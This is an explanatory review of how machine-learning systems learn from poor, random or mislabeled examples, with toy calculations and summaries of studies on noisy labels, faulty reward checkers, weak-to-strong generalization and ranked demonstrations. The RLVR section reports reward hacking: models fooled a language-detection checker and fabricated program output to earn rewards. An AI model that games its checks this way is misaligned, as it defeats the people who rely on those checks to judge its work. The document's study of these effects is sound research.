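# What models learn about intended behavior from deliberately poor or random examples

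## What a poor example can tell a learner

Developers train machine-learning systems largely on examples, such as recorded robot movements, labelled pictures or written answers. Many of these examples do not show the intended behavior, which is what the developers want the system to do. A robot may have moved at random, a person may have tried a task and failed, or a reader may have rejected an answer for a better one. Here, "poor example" means any of these.

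Poor examples are common because good ones are hard to produce. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey of how developers train language models on human judgments, notes that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Even material that passes for expert work has flaws. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Du and Xu, 2023) describes a situation familiar in practice, in which an unknown fraction of the demonstrations (recorded examples of someone or something carrying out a task) is optimal and nobody has marked which. Training on such material sometimes works well and sometimes teaches the wrong thing. When it works, researchers disagree about where the useful information comes from.

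### A robot, a rope and no goal

*Combining Self-Supervised Learning and Imitation for Vision-Based Rope Manipulation* (Nair, Chen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates what a learner can get from movements that have no purpose. A robot arm moved a rope around on a table, at times for more than twenty hours without help, with no target shape for the rope. Each time, the robot gripped the rope at a random point, lifted it, and dropped it between 1 and 15 centimeters away in a random direction. A camera took a picture before and after each movement.

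The team trained a neural network on these pairs of pictures to predict which movement had come between the first and the second. The robot was given a goal only at test time, as a series of photographs of a person arranging a rope step by step. The network received the current view of the rope and the next photograph, and the robot carried out the movement the network predicted would get from one to the other. The robot tied a knot in 19 of 50 attempts with the whole series of photographs, and in 11 with only the final one. The paper describes this as learning "how" from the robot's experience and getting "what" from the human pictures.

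Only about half of the robot's roughly 60,000 movements were random. The rest came from a later phase in which the robot aimed at one of 50 stored pictures of shapes that people had laid out by hand. A network trained on all 60,000 movements did much better than one trained on the 30,000 random ones alone, but Nair and colleagues could not tell whether the improvement came from the aiming or from the extra data.

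The random handling could not have revealed that anyone wanted a knot, however long it went on. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows the same gap in a simulation. The researchers trained a model to predict how a dot moves through two rooms, then had a planner search for moves that would bring the dot close to a chosen spot. When they reversed the sign in the planner's objective, the dot fled from a pursuer instead, without retraining. That test used good-quality recordings, not random ones. The same model worked equally well for seeking and fleeing, so the choice between them had to come from outside it. Robotics groups still build on this separation of prediction from goals. In *PlayPolicy* (2026), a robot's predictions of its surroundings improved steadily as recordings of its own undirected play grew from half an hour to five hours.

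### What an example can be about, and how it can be poor

The rope recordings showed how the world works but not what the goal was. For language models, an example can also show the form of an answer, including its length, its layout and that it stops once the question has been dealt with. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model trained on a great deal of text but not trained to answer people. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it correctly produced George W. Bush but didn't stop there, continuing with executive orders, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

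An example can be good in one of these respects and poor in another. Suppose a problem in the same textbook is to find the sum of all prime numbers below 20 and put the answer in a box. The correct answer is 77. A worked solution with an addition error and 75 in the box is still a good illustration of how to lay out a solution.

How a poor example was produced matters as much as what it is about. A random example is produced without any aim, so a learner may learn other things from it but nothing about the goal. A weak example comes from someone who was trying, such as a novice driver who drifts but mostly stays in the lane, so it partly reflects the goal. A failed example is an attempt that missed the goal entirely. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Adversarial Confidence Transfer* (2022) distinguishes suboptimal demonstrations from failed ones.

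Failed attempts can teach a model more about how objects behave than successful ones. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) compared video-prediction models trained on six hours of human demonstrations with models trained on six hours of a robot's own play, in which the robot often dropped, bumped or missed things. On successful grasps, the two had similar errors, 0.084 with the demonstrations and 0.082 with the play, on a standard measure of how different a predicted image looks from the real one. On missed grasps, the error was 0.080 with the demonstrations and 0.066 with the play. People recording demonstrations mostly succeed, so a model trained on them seldom sees a gripper close on air and predicts that event less accurately. A second model looked at the scene and proposed tasks for the robot to try, so the play was not random.

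To give a deliberately wrong example, someone must know the right answer and choose a different one. The example therefore depends on the goal as closely as a correct one does, but in the opposite direction. Whether a learner can use it depends on whether the learner recognizes that it is deliberately wrong.

Other answers count as poor because they lost a comparison. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from a public dataset, a user asked who the South African president is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The user preferred the longer reply. The shorter reply was wrong, since Zuma had left office by then, but it was also brief and unhedged, and a single comparison does not show which of these faults decided the user's choice. A losing answer is worse than the one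 it was compared with, but both may be excellent or both dreadful.

### What training methods do with poor examples

The effect of a poor example depends heavily on the training method. Most of the methods produce a policy, a rule that gives the probability π(a|s) of each action *a* in each situation *s*. The policy is now usually a neural network. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the reply.

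Behavior cloning, the simplest method, adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions more probable in the situations where they occurred. For language models, it is called supervised fine-tuning. The method copies good and bad actions alike, so a perfect clone of the rope-handling robot would keep picking up the rope at random points and dropping it in random places. Behavior cloning therefore suits examples that already show the intended behavior.

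Reinforcement learning adds a reward, a number measuring how good an action or its outcome is, and looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The learner usually gathers its own experience by trial and error. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) explains the offline setting, where the learner gets only a fixed set of recorded experience. The paper also describes the reward as defining what to do and the algorithm as working out how, the same split as between the photographs and the rope. Because the learner can't gather more experience, it matters how many of the possible situations and actions the recordings contain, which is called coverage.

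Recordings of bad actions become useful when they include rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2018) explains why a learner that estimates the value of actions can go wrong when it sees only good ones. It learns to assign a high value to the recorded action but has no grounds for assigning a low value to the alternatives, since every action might have done well in that situation. A recorded crash with a large negative reward shows the learner that at least one alternative is bad.

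Often nobody can write the reward down. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward a demonstrator was pursuing from what the demonstrator did. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) states the assumption that makes this possible, which is that the demonstrations are at least approximately optimal for the unknown reward. It lists unwanted motions in demonstrations as an open problem, and later work has tried to replace the assumption with formal models of human error.

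Preference learning requires only preference pairs, not demonstrations. A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, one labeled as chosen by a judge and the other as rejected. Under the standard model, these pairs show only the difference in reward between the two answers, not how good either one is on its own.

All of these methods have to cope with label noise, or wrong labels in training data. Noise is random if the errors are unrelated to the content, as when a tired annotator occasionally clicks the wrong button, and systematic if the errors lean one way. Lambert notes that longer answers can feel more thorough and trustworthy to people judging quickly, so hurried annotators will tend to err in favor of length, and hiring more of them will not remove that bias.

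In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program, rather than a judge, scores the model's answers. The model writes several answers to a question, the program gives each correct one a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, and training shifts the model toward the correct ones. The model thus generates its own poor examples, which are useful because they contrast with the correct ones. If every answer to a question is wrong, or every answer is correct, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. Lambert reports that many developers therefore restrict training to problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time.

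### One move, measured in bits

A toy case puts numbers on what a flawed demonstrator conveys. A goal lies either to the left or to the right, with equal odds. A learner watches a demonstrator who knows where the goal is and who, on each move, steps toward it with probability *p* and away from it with probability 1 − *p*. Before the first move the learner lacks exactly one bit of information, the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. One move supplies

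I = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H(p), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the demonstrator's errors are. It is largest, at one full bit, when *p* is one half.

| *p* | Demonstrator | Bits about the goal per move | Probability that the goal is on the right, after one step right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | skilled | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | weak but trying | 0.03 | 0.6 |
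| 0.5 | random | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | reliably wrong | 0.53 | 0.1 |

The figures in the table are for a learner that knows *p*. Such a learner can get exactly as much information from the reliably wrong demonstrator as from the skilled one, because it can treat the opposite of each step as correct.

The weak demonstrator conveys about one eighteenth as much per move as the skilled one, but the moves add up. If slips are independent of one another, 100 moves will typically include 60 toward the goal and 40 away from it. Each surplus step multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and twenty surplus steps bring them to about 3,300 to 1. A million moves from the random demonstrator leave the odds where they started. (They may still be worth recording. If the learner can see where each step ends up, it finds out what stepping left does, which is roughly what the robot found out about its rope.)

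Whether the learner infers the right goal depends mostly on whether it knows *p*. Suppose the goal is on the right and the demonstrator steps toward it with probability *p* = 0.1, but the learner assumes *p* = 0.9. In ten moves, the demonstrator steps left about nine times and right about once. Each left step multiplies the learner's odds in favor of "left" by nine, and each right step divides them by nine. If the learner starts with even odds, it ends up favoring the wrong answer by about 43 million to one. More data from the same demonstrator make it even more certain.

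A more cautious learner might give equal weight to *p* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.1. This avoids the false certainty, but the learner finds out nothing about the goal, however many moves it sees. A long run of steps to the right fits a skilled demonstrator whose goal is on the right exactly as well as a contrary one whose goal is on the left. To tell them apart, the learner needs information from outside the recording. In a single trial with a known goal, one step toward that goal would raise the probability that the demonstrator is the skilled one from 0.5 to 0.9.

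An example known to be wrong is as informative as a correct one only when there are two possible answers. With four answers, all equally likely initially, a correct example provides two bits of information. An example known to be wrong, but otherwise chosen at random, rules out only one answer and provides about 0.42 bits. In an open-ended task such as tying a knot, nearly every sequence of movements is wrong, so a learner gains almost no information from ruling one out.

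### Five views and three disputes

Researchers differ on what makes poor examples useful. In the study of noisy labels, the traditional answer is that errors cancel out over many examples. People who work on preference learning look at the difference between two examples, so even two mediocre answers can be useful if one is better than the other. A common view in robotics and offline reinforcement learning is that a model can learn how the world works from poor data, but the goal has to come from somewhere else. Some researchers who train language models hold that poor examples mainly bring out abilities the model already has. Others warn that training on bad examples can lead a model to infer that it is meant to play a bad character, which can affect its behavior far beyond the subject of the examples.

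These views conflict on three questions. The first is whether training needs any good examples, since a comparison of two weak answers, or an ability the model already has, might make them unnecessary. The second is whether marking an example as bad stops a model from copying it. Preference learning relies on such marks, and anyone who worries about bad characters has reason to ask how reliable they are. The third is whether human mistakes can reveal human values. In the left-or-right case, the question is whether a learner can find out *p* without already knowing where the goal is.

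## The view that errors cancel out over many examples

The weak demonstrator in the left-or-right case stepped toward the goal only six times in ten, but a hundred of its moves were enough to locate the goal with near certainty. Researchers who study noisy labels have built on this effect a general theory that a learner can recover the intended behavior from examples that are often wrong, as long as the errors are random and the examples are plentiful.

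### Why the right answer stays in the majority

Suppose that people sort pictures into cats and dogs, and that a slip turns each label into its opposite with probability *r*, whatever the picture shows. Let *q* be the probability that a careful person would call a given picture a cat. The recorded label is "cat" if a careful "cat" survives or a careful "dog" flips, so its probability is

q′ = (1 − r)q + r(1 − q) = (1 − 2r)q + r.

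Subtracting one half from both sides gives

q′ − ½ = (1 − 2r)(q − ½).

When *r* is below one half, the factor 1 − 2r is positive, so the recorded labels favor the same answer as the careful ones, but less strongly. With *r* at 0.3, a picture that careful people would always call a cat gets that label 70 percent of the time. A learner that predicts the more common label for each kind of picture therefore makes the same choices as one trained on perfect labels. This fails when *r* is one half or more, as it did with the random and the reliably wrong demonstrators. *VILD* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2019), a paper on imitating demonstrators of mixed skill, cites a 1988 study by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird for this setting.

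Averaging out errors takes extra data. The lean shrinks by the factor 1 − 2r, while the chance fluctuation in an average of *n* labels shrinks only as 1/√n, so detecting a lean half as large takes four times as many labels. The number of labels needed therefore grows as 1/(1 − 2r)², which is about 1.6 times as many at an error rate of 10 percent, 6.25 times at 30 percent, 25 times at 40 percent and 2,500 times at 49 percent. Noisy labels can still be cheaper overall, for example if labels with 30 percent errors cost a tenth as much as clean ones.

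A dataset seldom contains many labels for the same picture, so in practice the averaging happens across similar pictures. A network that has to fit one rule to thousands of pictures can't also fit random errors, because they follow no rule. If the network is large enough to memorize individual labels, it can learn the errors too, so whether they cancel depends on the network as well as on the labels.

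### Correcting for unequal error rates

Errors are often more common in one direction than in the other. If the users of an email service leave 60 percent of spam unreported and wrongly report 10 percent of genuine mail, obvious spam is labeled "spam" only 40 percent of the time, so its majority label is wrong.

Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues worked out a remedy in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). It changes the loss, the penalty that training assigns to a prediction that disagrees with the label. Let *a* be the share of spam recorded as genuine and *b* the share of genuine mail recorded as spam. For a given prediction, let ℓ₁ be the penalty if the message is spam and ℓ₀ the penalty if it is genuine. The corrected penalties are

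- for a message recorded as spam, [(1 − b)ℓ₁ − aℓ₀] / (1 − a − b);
- for a message recorded as genuine, [(1 − a)ℓ₀ − bℓ₁] / (1 − a − b).

With *a* at 0.6 and *b* at 0.1, these penalties are 3ℓ₁ − 2ℓ₀ and (4ℓ₀ − ℓ₁)/3. Ten spam messages produce, on average, four records of "spam" and six of "genuine". Their penalties add up to 12ℓ₁ − 8ℓ₀ + 8ℓ₀ − 2ℓ₁, or 10ℓ₁, the same total as for ten correctly labeled spam messages. The same holds for genuine mail. The learner therefore gets the right training signal on average, even though most of its spam is mislabeled.

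The correction requires knowing *a* and *b*. It becomes unstable as 1 − a − b approaches zero, because dividing by a small number magnifies chance fluctuations. Most importantly, it assumes that errors depend only on the true label. If users mainly overlook the cleverest scams, a single pair of rates will not describe their errors, and the filter will keep missing those scams. Rewards can be corrected in a similar way. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier work showing that a learner can construct a new reward that is right on average if it has an estimate of how the original reward signal goes wrong.

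### Imitators that beat their sources

A classifier only has to pick the more likely label, but behavior cloning also copies the errors. Tangkaratt and colleagues point out that ordinary imitation of a mix of experts and amateurs produces a policy that averages their decisions and tends to perform at an average level.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, showed how an imitator can nonetheless outperform everyone it imitates. If *k* players contribute equally to the data and player *i* chooses move *y* in position *x* with probability fᵢ(y|x), a perfect imitator learns the average

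f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x).

Playing moves at random from this distribution earns the average of the players' results, which can't exceed the best player's. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are, makes the model favor its most probable move more strongly, and near zero it chooses that move every time. Zhang and colleagues proved that the model beats the best player at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always choosing the most probable move would beat that player.

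Low temperature therefore works like a majority vote. Suppose that every player finds the best move 40 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of six bad moves, each with a probability of 10 percent. A faithful copy does the same, but a low-temperature copy always plays the best move. If the players instead share one tempting blunder and choose it 45 percent of the time, the low-temperature copy makes that blunder every time and plays worse than any of them. The theorem covers a single expert who errs at random and a group of experts who are each reliable in a different part of the game, but it does not apply when most of them make the same mistake.

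To test this, the team trained small language models on human chess games from Lichess. The training data contained only the moves and results, not the players' ratings, the rules or the board. The three models learned from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Each then played 300 games against a chess program set to three strengths. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at a level of about 1500. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, as one would expect if weak players mostly play sensibly and lose through occasional blunders that differ from player to player.

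The 1500 model did not surpass its sources. Zhang and colleagues connect this to diversity and conclude that a majority vote helps in practice only when the play in the data is varied enough. Even in chess, which has an enormous supply of games, errors stopped canceling out at a fairly modest level of skill.

### What a student inherits from a weak teacher

A single teacher that labels everything by one flawed rule is a harder case than the chess players, who had different faults. Burns and colleagues (2023) tested this case in language models by fine-tuning a strong pretrained model only on a weaker model's predictions. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) reports that in their study, a GPT-4-level student with a GPT-2-level teacher closed a substantial part of the gap between them. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization.

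Averaging over repeated labels can't explain the improvement, because the teacher gives the same wrong answer to the same question each time. Current theory attributes the improvement to what the student can copy. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact account of this for a student whose predictions are a linear function of its training labels. For example, suppose the truth is a straight line and the student can only draw straight lines. If the teacher's answers wiggle around the true line, the student can't reproduce the wiggles and draws something close to the truth. But if the teacher's answers form a line that is too steep, the student copies the mistake in full.

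In symbols, let *f* be the truth, *e* the teacher's error, *P* the operation that keeps only what the student can represent, and ‖·‖² the mean squared size of a function. For this kind of student,

student's error = ‖f − Pf‖² + ‖Pe‖².

The first term is the part of the truth that the student can't represent, and the second is the part of the teacher's error that the student reproduces. The student beats the teacher if the error it filters out, ‖e − Pe‖², is larger than the part of the truth it can't represent. Li and Cai give an example with two sets of teachers, each with an average squared error of 5. A student of one set has an error of 3, and a student of the other has an error of 6. We can't predict which will happen from the teachers' accuracy. Unlimited unlabeled data wouldn't be enough either, because two situations can look identical without correct labels and still require opposite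 choices of teacher.

Zeinalpour and Najafi found that the amount of data can also act as a filter. In their basic setting, teacher and student are linear models of the same kind, and the student trains to completion on *m* examples labeled by the teacher. The student outperforms the teacher only for a middle range of *m*. With too few labels, it learns too little of the truth, and with too many, it reproduces the teacher's noise. In some versions of the problem, the range has no upper limit below the number of dimensions, or splits in two. They cite a large 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues, in which language-model students also lost their advantage once they had seen enough of the teacher's output.

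This reverses the advice from the theory of random flips, where more data always help. It also credits the student, rather than the examples, with filtering out errors. The proofs are for linear models, though, and full fine-tuning of a language model could filter errors in other ways.

### Checkers that make mistakes

In RLVR, a checking program's verdict replaces the label, and the verdict is often wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. Rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format. In one audit, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted from 53.8 to 95.2 percent of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Tests for computer programs tend to make the opposite error and accept incorrect programs.

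The quantity that matters for random errors is

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate,

the probability that the checker accepts a correct answer minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one. It equals the 1 − a − b of the spam example, and if both kinds of answer flip at the same rate *r*, it equals 1 − 2r. A correct answer earns, on average, J more than a wrong one. The usual RLVR algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer's reward with the average of a group of answers to the same question. A constant bonus for every answer therefore drops out, and only the difference J remains.

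The table works this out for a model that answers correctly half the time.

| Checker accepts correct answers | Checker accepts wrong answers | J | Correct answer's average reward, compared with the group's | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 0.6 | +0.30 | toward correct answers |
| 30% | 5% | 0.25 | +0.125 | toward correct answers, more slowly |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 | no consistent direction |
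| 30% | 60% | −0.3 | −0.15 | toward wrong answers |

A checker that accepts 30 percent of correct answers and 5 percent of wrong ones rejects most correct answers. It still trains the model in the right direction, because it is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how this plays out over time. If *w* is the probability of a wrong answer, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, then on average

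dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)².

Everything multiplying −J is positive, so J alone determines the direction. When J is above zero, *w* falls toward 0, when J is zero, it stays put, and when J is below zero, it rises toward 1. (Some models have improved even with purely random rewards, where J is zero, which suggests that training can bring out abilities they already had.)

Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with J above zero slows learning but doesn't change its outcome. They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps. By the label calculation, the same J would require four times as many examples, because that calculation allows for chance fluctuations, while their formula follows only the average movement. They tested the prediction by training a small Qwen model to write Python programs and artificially corrupting the verdicts on those programs. Accuracy rose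 when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

The claim about the outcome is less well supported than the claim about direction. According to Gupta and Joshi, runs with a J of 0.3 ended with scores of 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, against 20.8 with clean rewards. Longer training might have closed the gap, but many developers penalize moving far from the starting model, and training with that penalty can settle permanently at a worse level. Models also differ in ways that J does not capture. In another experiment in the survey, a Qwen model scored 72.02 on a standard set of math problems after training with 40 percent of the rewards flipped, against 75.85 with none flipped, while a Llama model from Meta collapsed with 30 percent flipped.

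### Wrong answer keys

Randomly flipped verdicts are a simplification. A more common fault is an answer key that is wrong about one question, so that the checker makes the same mistake every time the question comes up. No correct answer to that question can pass, so the true-positive rate is zero. J for the question is zero if the model never produces the answer in the key, and negative if it sometimes does.

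Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call the first kind of wrong label inactive and the second active. An inactive label wastes the question because every attempt scores zero, while an active label rewards a mistake. Inactive labels can still limit learning when data are scarce. Their Qwen model averaged 24.8 on six math tests before training. After training on 800 problems, it averaged 44.5 with 10 percent inactive labels and 36.1 with 50 percent.

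Two studies from 2026 reached seemingly opposite conclusions about training on wrong answer keys. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on up to 2,048 problems in mathematics, science and graph puzzles. They replaced the correct answers to a chosen share of the problems with the model's own most frequent wrong answers. With 30 percent of the answers replaced, most models did nearly as well as with all correct answers. The Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70 percent replaced. Performance deteriorated from 50 percent for Qwen on graph puzzles and for Llama in mathematics and science.

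Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, first checked the labels behind earlier reports of tolerance to noise. The labels were supposedly wrong answers from a Qwen math model, but eight in a first sample of 20 were right. The answer key had listed only one of several valid answers, or the checking program had failed to recognize an equivalent form. After a larger check using GPT-5 Pro, a second model as judge and manual inspection of samples, the researchers removed 16.4 percent of the data and kept 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

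A model trained entirely on these wrong answers scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, than one trained on correct answers. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10 percent to 9.8 at 100 percent, averaged over several tests. With 50 percent wrong labels, Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to the basic algorithm. None was consistently better, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean labels. One of the five, a method related to the corrected loss, failed even though the researchers gave it the true error rates. One would expect this, because the method assumes that errors don't depend on the question, and in this data they did.

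Naturally occurring errors reduced accuracy too. Zhu and Kang also checked 600 examples from a widely used dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 percent less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

Gupta and Joshi attribute the disagreement in this literature to whether the noise comes from random flips or the model's own mistakes. That explanation fits some of the studies but not the one by Rahman and colleagues, who also used the model's own mistakes. Part of the disagreement arises because Rahman and colleagues tested whether a model still improved, while Zhu and Kang tested whether it matched a model trained on clean labels. Even the model trained only on wrong answers did slightly better than before training when it had one attempt at each problem, but it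 did worse when it had several, which suggests that training had narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

Some of the tolerance might also be due to "wrong" answers that were actually right, but probably not all of it. If 16.4 percent of the replacement answers in Rahman and colleagues' data were right, the true corruption rate would be about 59 percent instead of 70 percent. More than 28 percent of the replacements would have to be right to bring the rate below half.

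There is also no reason to expect the limit on wrong labels to be one half. Yang and colleagues observed that, early in training, accuracy on mislabeled problems rose about as fast as accuracy on correctly labeled ones. Their explanation is that learning to solve one problem helps with others, while training on a wrong label mostly teaches the model that one wrong answer. In their analysis, the tolerable share of wrong labels depends on the strength of this transfer, and the model must initially favor the right answer over the wrong label. This would explain why a model that is good at mathematics tolerates more wrong labels in that subject than a weaker model does.

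An experiment by Rahman and colleagues supports that reading. They further trained a Llama base model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on written-out reasoning. The model then learned successfully with 70 percent of the keys corrupted, which it had not done when fine-tuned without the extra mathematics. Models therefore seem to tolerate wrong labels mainly when they already reason well about the subject. The evidence for this is narrow, however, because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

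Zhu and Kang's negative result covers only the five algorithms they tried. Yang and colleagues developed another method, which replaces an answer key with the model's majority answer once that answer has become steadily more common. With 50 percent inactive labels, the method raised the average score from 36.1 to 44.9. For wrong answers that the model could produce, the average gain across noise levels was 3.9 percent. Because the method is again a majority vote, if the model's most common answer is wrong, it will replace the key with that wrong answer.

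### Errors that all point the same way

Averaging over many examples reduces random errors but not a bias that the examples share. Suppose each recorded score equals the true score plus a fixed bias *b* and a random error of typical size *s*. The average of *n* scores then differs from the true score by *b* plus a random error of about s/√n. If *b* is 0.5 and *s* is 2, increasing *n* from 16 to 10,000 reduces the random part from 0.5 to 0.02 but leaves the bias at 0.5. The hurried annotators' preference for long answers is a bias of this kind.

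In reinforcement learning, a systematic error can also grow, because the model's behavior determines how often the error occurs. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on sums of decimal numbers, where the researchers always knew the right answer and could give the checker any fault. Two models started at about 20 percent accuracy and reached about 90 percent with a perfect checker. Moderate random errors in the checker mostly slowed their learning.

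Systematic rejections of correct answers were surprisingly harmless. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. An OLMo model, from the Allen Institute for AI, instead learned to repeat English words, which fooled the program that detected the language. Both models could avoid the checker's error and still get rewards for correct sums.

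When the checker systematically accepted wrong answers, it did lasting damage. In one test, it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and in another, any answer containing "python". Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3 percent for "Certainly" and 0.6 percent for "python", against 85.6 percent with a perfect checker. The results differed because of the habits that came with each word. A model that opened with "Certainly" usually went on to do the sum properly, and it stopped improving once every answer earned a reward. A model that wrote "python" produced something that looked like a program and then made up the program's output.

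To predict whether rewarding a phrase would lead to a plateau or collapse, Egashira and colleagues compared the correctness of answers containing it with that of the model's other answers. Rewarding a common phrase led to a plateau if the phrase tended to accompany correct answers, and to collapse if it tended to accompany wrong ones. Rare phrases that accompanied wrong answers usually disappeared before they did harm.

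The checker's error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of the outcome. One faulty checker accepted answers slightly above or below the true sum, and training plateaued. When the researchers changed it to accept near misses on only one side, it made fewer mistakes at first, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. Near misses on one side teach the model to overestimate or to underestimate, whereas near misses on both sides have no common direction. Measuring J only once has the same weakness, because the false-positive rate can climb almost to 1 as the model learns what the checker will accept.

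Training for longer does not help, but occasionally using a reliable checker can. With a perfect checker on one step in ten, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required a perfect checker on every second step. In most of these runs, the model learned to get the sum right but also kept producing whatever the faulty checker rewarded.

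## The view that the difference between two examples teaches

Researchers who study preference learning hold that a model can learn from the difference between two bad examples to do better than both, as long as one is known to be worse. Averaging examples doesn't remove a fault they all share, but a bias common to two scores cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

If each answer is a point on a map, where east means better reasoning and north means more rambling, a weak answer might lie 3 km east and 4 km north of the origin, and a weaker one 2 km east and 4 km north. A model whose own answers lie 6 km east and 1 km north gets worse in both respects if it copies the weak answer. But the step from the weaker answer to the weak one runs 1 km due east, because both ramble equally. If the model takes that step from its own position, it reaches 7 km east, farther than either example.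 The step helps only if the weak answer was correctly judged to be the better of the two, and it does not show how far east the model should go.

### From failed demonstrations to ranked ones

Early versions of the idea came from robotics. In inverse reinforcement learning, many rewards usually fit the same demonstrations equally well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) used failed demonstrations to narrow the choice. Failures are often easy to collect. For example, people fail while learning to drive, and a non-expert can demonstrate many kinds of failure in a safe simulator.

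Their method describes behavior by features, such as how often a robot comes close to a person, and treats the reward as a weighted sum of these features. The ordinary approach adjusts the weights until the learner's average feature counts match those of the successful demonstrations. Shiarlis and colleagues added a second weight for each feature,

second weight = (learner's count − count in failed demonstrations) / λ,

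where a smaller λ makes the failures matter more. Suppose that the robot comes close to a person four times per trip in the failed demonstrations and once per trip in the learner's current behavior. With λ at 10, the second weight is −0.3. Each close pass now costs the learner 0.3, which pushes its behavior further from the failures.

A failed attempt is rarely wrong in every respect. A robot that bumped into somebody may have been heading for the right place, just as successful robots do. As the learner comes to match the successes, its count for that feature also approaches the count in the failures, and the second weight shrinks toward zero. The failures therefore mainly influence the features in which they differ from the successes. In simulated and real tests of robots moving around people, the method generalized better than one that used only successes, especially when successes were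 scarce. In *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, Wu and Cao (2025) used a related idea for tasks where rewards are rare. They trained a network to measure how much a learner's behavior differs from past failures and turned that measure into a frequent reward.

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, did without successful demonstrations. Their method, T-REX, takes poor demonstrations ranked from worst to best and looks for a reward that explains the ranking. It uses a formula for comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two examples, the probability that a judge prefers A is

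P(A over B) = exp r(A) / [exp r(A) + exp r(B)] = logistic(r(A) − r(B)),

where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal rewards give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 2 and 1 fit a comparison exactly as well as rewards of −8 and −9. Two dreadful demonstrations can thus be as informative as two excellent ones, provided that somebody can tell which is better.

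In T-REX, a neural network assigns a reward to each frame of a recording, and r(A) is the sum of those rewards over clip A. Training minimizes −log P for the known order of many pairs of clips. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning has the problem that a reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstrator's behavior optimal. Here, that reward would give every clip the same total, so it can't account for one clip ranking above another. Once trained, the network can score situations that no demonstrator reached, and reinforcement learning then searches for behavior that scores highly.

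*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removed the need for a person to rank anything. Its method, D-REX, clones a demonstrator's behavior and then deliberately makes the clone worse by having it move at random with probability ε. In tests on Atari video games, ε ranged from 0.02 to 1, and the method ranked every run with less noise above every run with more. Whatever becomes rarer as the noise increases is probably something the demonstrator was trying to achieve, and whatever becomes more common is probably something to avoid. Random behavior conveys nothing about the goal on its own, but here it serves as the bottom of a ranking. The information about the goal comes from the demonstrator, who must be clearly better than random.

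The table compares each method's learned player with the best demonstration it received. The two studies used different demonstrations.

| Game | T-REX: best demonstration | T-REX: learned player | D-REX: best demonstration | D-REX: learned player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
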